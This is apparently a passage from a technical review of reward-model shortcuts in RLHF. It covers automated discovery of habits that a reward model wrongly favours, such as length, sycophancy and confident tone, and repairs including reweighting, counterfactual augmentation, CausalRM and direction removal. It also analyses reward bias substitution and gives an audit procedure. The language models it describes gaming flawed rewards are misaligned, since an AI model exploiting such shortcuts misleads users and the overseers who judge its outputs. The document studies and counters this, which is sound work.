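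To find such habits automatically, Baldo and colleagues gave a language model 32 scored responses every five steps and asked it to describe undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour. A separate counselling run, which penalised each behaviour once it was found, produced 20 descriptions. More than 90% of the replies from the model trained without penalties matched at least one.

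These habits are only candidate shortcuts. "Galactic" may have spread because the word itself raises the reward model's score, or because something else about stories set in space does. Replacing the word and scoring the stories again would help distinguish these explanations.

One training run will not find everything either. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model on examples of the habits they had found, and trained a new language model against it, the benchmark results fell again and most of the new model's habits were different. Scoring edited pairs for the new habits with the old reward model would show whether it already had these weaknesses or the retraining created them.

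In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model to guide each response, as it is generated, towards text that the reward model scores wrongly. This avoids training a language model and needs no list of suspected features, but it produces individual failures, so the auditor still has to work out what they have in common.

Best-of-n can only select from what the starting model writes, and training has much the same limit. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different language models to check a repair, and the same precaution makes sense when searching for shortcuts.

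## Removing a confirmed shortcut and checking the result

Once edited pairs have confirmed a shortcut, developers can repair the reward model in four main ways.

| Repair | Retraining | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the training data | yes | acts on the source of the shortcut | can teach the opposite bias |
| Add counterfactual examples | yes | can cover shortcuts nobody has named | depends on accurate rewriting |
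| Subtract the feature's contribution from the score | no | cheap and easy to undo | needs a formula for the feature's effect |
| Remove a direction inside the model | no | needs only examples of the feature | can remove useful information too |

### Changing the data or the training

Developers can relabel pairs, as in the LMArena experiment with refusals, or rebalance them, as in the repair of the CivilComments classifiers. Another method, patterning, calculates a weight for every training pair. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and sampled many slightly different versions of its parameters. If the versions with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to have a lower loss on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where style favours the incorrect answer, then giving that pair more weight should improve results on that split. They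 estimated this relationship for every pair, calculated weights intended to raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy, and retrained the model.

Over five training runs, average accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard split and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy split, shrinking the gap from 45 points to 17. RM-Bench was used both to set the repair's target and to measure its result, so the loss of only 1.4 points on RewardBench 2 is better evidence that the repair did little harm overall. But accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this collapse to a small class of training pairs, which was possible because every weight belongs to a pair that a person can read.

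Crome, which Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced, adds new examples and needs no list of shortcuts. A language model names the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The better version gets the preferred label. Such rewrites often change other features too, e.g. a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also shows the reward model pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If d is the difference between the two scores, the penalty for a tie is

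−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The penalty is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Neither answer fits the question, so any preference between them presumably comes from something other than relevance.

Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, reached 83.5% but did better than Crome on the difficult chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%). In a variant that compares two answers directly, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of changes, such as rewording, that should not affect the ranking. A reward model could in principle learn to ignore style when both answers are irrelevant but not otherwise. These results make that less likely, but they don't show whether a particular shortcut has gone. For a known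 shortcut, the auditor could add some of the edited pairs from the reliance test to the training data as ties and keep the rest for a retest.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture instead. Its model, CausalRM, splits the network's internal state into "causal" and "non-causal" factors and calculates the score from the causal ones alone. A decoder has to rebuild the original state from both groups, which discourages the model from discarding information. A small extra network, called an adversary, learns to predict the human choice from the non-causal factors, and training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail.

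These objectives do not guarantee that shortcuts are placed among the non-causal factors. If longer answers usually won in the training data, length helps predict which answer was preferred. The preference loss then favours keeping length among the causal factors, and the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal ones. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from its test results. Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. When they added it to 30% of all test responses, CausalRM was 1.7 points less accurate than a version trained and tested without the opening. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points.

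CausalRM also did better on ordinary data. It chose the preferred answer in 70.1% of mathematics pairs, compared with 67.9% for the standard model, and in 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 70.6%. Language models trained with CausalRM's scores solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard model's scores. CausalRM's average score barely varied with answer length, but that comparison used different answers rather than edited versions of the same ones.

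### Correcting a finished reward model

Subtracting a feature's contribution requires regressing the score on the candidate features. If the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.5, the corrected score is the old score minus 0.5 times the length. A straight line may fit badly, so some methods fit a curve instead.

Mechanistic reward shaping, the method that Fein and colleagues propose, removes a direction inside the model. For length, they collect the network's final internal state for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction p. For each new response with internal state h, they replace h with

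h − α (p · h) p

where p · h measures how far the state extends along the direction, and α is the strength of the removal, normally 1. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so this is also a subtraction from the score. The difference is that the network's own representation supplies the measure of the feature. If one unit along p adds 0.25 to the score, an answer at 2.0 loses 0.5 and an answer at 0.4 loses 0.1.

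Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for five biases and found all five in every model. They consider the last two in the table too entangled with useful information for this repair.

| Bias | Before the repair | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | correlation with score up to 0.61 (DeBERTa, an older model) | 0.07 |
| Expressed uncertainty | accuracy 22.6% lower when the correct answer is hedged | smaller penalty in all five models |
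| Position of the answer in a list | deviations of 2–28% between positions | clearly smaller in three models |
| Agreement with the user | wrong suggestions accepted in 24–63% of cases | no gain without a loss elsewhere |
| Style of particular language models | average correlation about 0.1, up to 0.4 for single models | not suited to the method |

The agreement figures cover only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. Removing the direction made the models accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones.

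The repairs had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair, stayed at 70.1% after the uncertainty repair, and was 69.3% with all three repairs combined. Fein and colleagues call the repaired models non-inferior, but their margin is 5 points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard, so the observed loss of 0.8 points is more reassuring than the test. They also used the reward models to select the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems. The average size of the correlation between length and score within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

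The right removal strength differs between models. Another test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for "low", "medium" or "high" stated confidence and the correctness of its own choice. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Half-strength removal left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

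### How a repair can move the problem

Removing a reward for one feature can change how much a trained language model uses another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They start from the regression repair, which they describe as a projection. On the audit distribution, it sets the chosen feature's coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so repeating the regression on the same texts will always show success.

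Suppose a score equals 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence, where confidence means how certain the answer sounds. In the starting model's answers, both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.4, because long answers tend to contain more hedging. If the features are normally distributed, the idealised solution for RLHF moves their means to

length: (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3) / β

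confidence: (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5) / β

Longer answers contain more hedging, so rewarding length keeps confidence down, and removing that reward lets confidence rise. The table shows the means at β = 0.5, including a case where the penalty is too strong.

| Net reward per unit of length | Mean length after training | Mean confidence after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no repair) | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 0 (exact repair) | −0.24 | 0.60 |
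| −0.5 (penalty twice as large) | −1.24 | 1.00 |

Mean confidence triples after the exact repair, even though the reward for confidence is 0.3 in every row and a regression on the audit texts would correctly show no change in that reward. In general, removing a coefficient a changes the mean of another feature by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's answers.

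### Why audit texts cannot certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by whether the trained language model's responses earn a higher true reward and whether any other spurious feature of those responses shifts.

| True reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| rises | successful mitigation | contaminated success |
| unchanged | no effective change | neutral substitution |
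| falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

They prove that no measurement on the audit texts alone can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit text. The proof uses one reward model, one repair and one set of audit texts with four different starting models. The reward model's score is the sum of a target feature, another spurious feature and the true reward, and the repair removes the target feature. The table shows the resulting changes at β = 1. The third row uses a correlation of 0.25, but any small positive correlation would work.

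| Target's correlation with the other feature | Target's correlation with true reward | Change in the other feature | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The correlations occur in the starting models' answers, which the audit does not include. The audit uses the same information in all four cases, so every benchmark result is the same.

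The definition counts a shift in either direction as substitution. In the second and third rows, the other spurious feature becomes less common, which few people would call substitution. This doesn't undermine the result, because changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes the feature more common and doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

If the audit texts come from the starting model and β is known, the auditor can weight each text by exp(score/β) to estimate what training would produce. A more important limit is that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting model rarely writes, which is where the more extreme shortcuts are likely to appear.

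Their sufficient condition is to measure the true reward and the other spurious features on the responses of language models trained against the old score and the repaired one. The proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. In practice, the auditor has only a judge's estimate of the true reward and an incomplete list of spurious features.

The outcome can also depend on the texts used to fit the repair. In a simulation where the score contained the square of the target feature, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average value of that feature in the audit texts. This changed the fitted coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4 and the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

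### A length penalty in practice

To test for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They did four runs with each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
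| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused their changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these changes and approved the model.

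Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. The rise in confidence fits the two-feature example, but the experiment does not show that this rise caused the loss of accuracy, because pressure to be brief could have harmed open answers directly. The penalty was also a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the reward model's own length bias. At the highest setting, an answer 34 tokens shorter gained 2.7 points, enough to win 94% of Bradley–Terry comparisons. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about excessive penalties than about exact repairs.

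They also tested published repairs with best-of-n selection. Huang and colleagues' length calibration fits a curve to length and score. Across all answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between the two from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five reward models now scored shorter answers higher. In three of them, this effect was stronger than the original length effect. On school mathematics, the calibration lowered one model's best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points.

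None of the 30 mitigation papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports the evidence needed to confirm that its repair worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests. Another 12 report gains on optimised responses but do not track a stated list of other spurious features in those responses. The other 13 do not measure the true reward on optimised responses. Most of these repairs may still have worked, since the survey shows missing measurements rather than failures. None of the papers measured confidence on optimised responses, which is the most obvious gap because length penalties discourage hedging.

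### When part of the reliance is legitimate

A repair that removes all reliance on length may make a reward model worse, because longer answers can contain more information. The classification by Lamparth and colleagues can't split a feature into legitimate and illegitimate parts, so it treats length as relevant whenever the true reward depends on length. A repair for sycophancy that made every answer longer would therefore not count as substitution, even if most of the extra text were padding.

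They suggest removing only part of the feature's contribution and varying the share removed from 0 to 1. If some share raises the true reward, full removal went too far and a weaker repair is enough. If none does, they conclude that the repair removed something informative. That conclusion is doubtful, because no share helps in the overcorrection case above, even though the target feature there is spurious by construction. Partial removal also needs a measure of the true reward, and a judge biased toward long answers will favor leaving more of the length bias in place.

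A narrower target avoids some of this difficulty. For example, Fein and colleagues use the rule that length should not make an incorrect answer score higher than a correct one. An auditor can apply the same idea to open questions with two kinds of edited pair, one that adds repetition and one that adds relevant facts. The repaired model should still reward the added facts but not the repetition. If it does not reward the facts, the repair has removed part of the intended attribute.

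### A procedure for checking a repair

The following procedure combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with the reliance tests described earlier.

1. Before the repair, set aside some counterfactual pairs and list the correlates to track. The list should include length, confidence and sycophancy, plus any feature that correlates with the repaired one in the starting model's answers.
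2. After the repair, retest the feature on the reserved pairs, separately for each topic. A new penalty is as much a failure as a remaining reward.
3. Compare the spread of the scores before and after. If the standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.8, training at β = 0.1 has the same effect as training on rescaled scores at β = 0.125. Weaker optimisation could then be mistaken for a successful repair.
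4. Optimise against both the old and the repaired score, using best-of-n or a short training run. Repeat this with a starting model from a different family, because the outcome depends on the starting model.
5. Measure the repaired feature, its correlates and the intended attribute on the optimised responses. The judge should not share the reward model's training data or instructions.

The formula −ρa/β helps with the first step because it predicts which correlates will move and in which direction. If length has a coefficient of 0.5 and correlates at −0.4 with confidence and 0.05 with the use of lists, confidence should move eight times as far as the use of lists.

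Detecting a small shift requires a large sample. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 between responses, detecting a rise of 0.04 with 80% power takes about 390 independent responses from each model. Training runs also differ by chance, so one run per score is not enough. Tracking several correlates raises the risk of a false alarm. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk to miss fewer real shifts, which is reasonable if the auditor then repeats the measurement on new responses.

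A clean result covers only the features on the list, so the auditor should run the screen again on the optimised responses. New patterns may appear in them, as happened after Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model.
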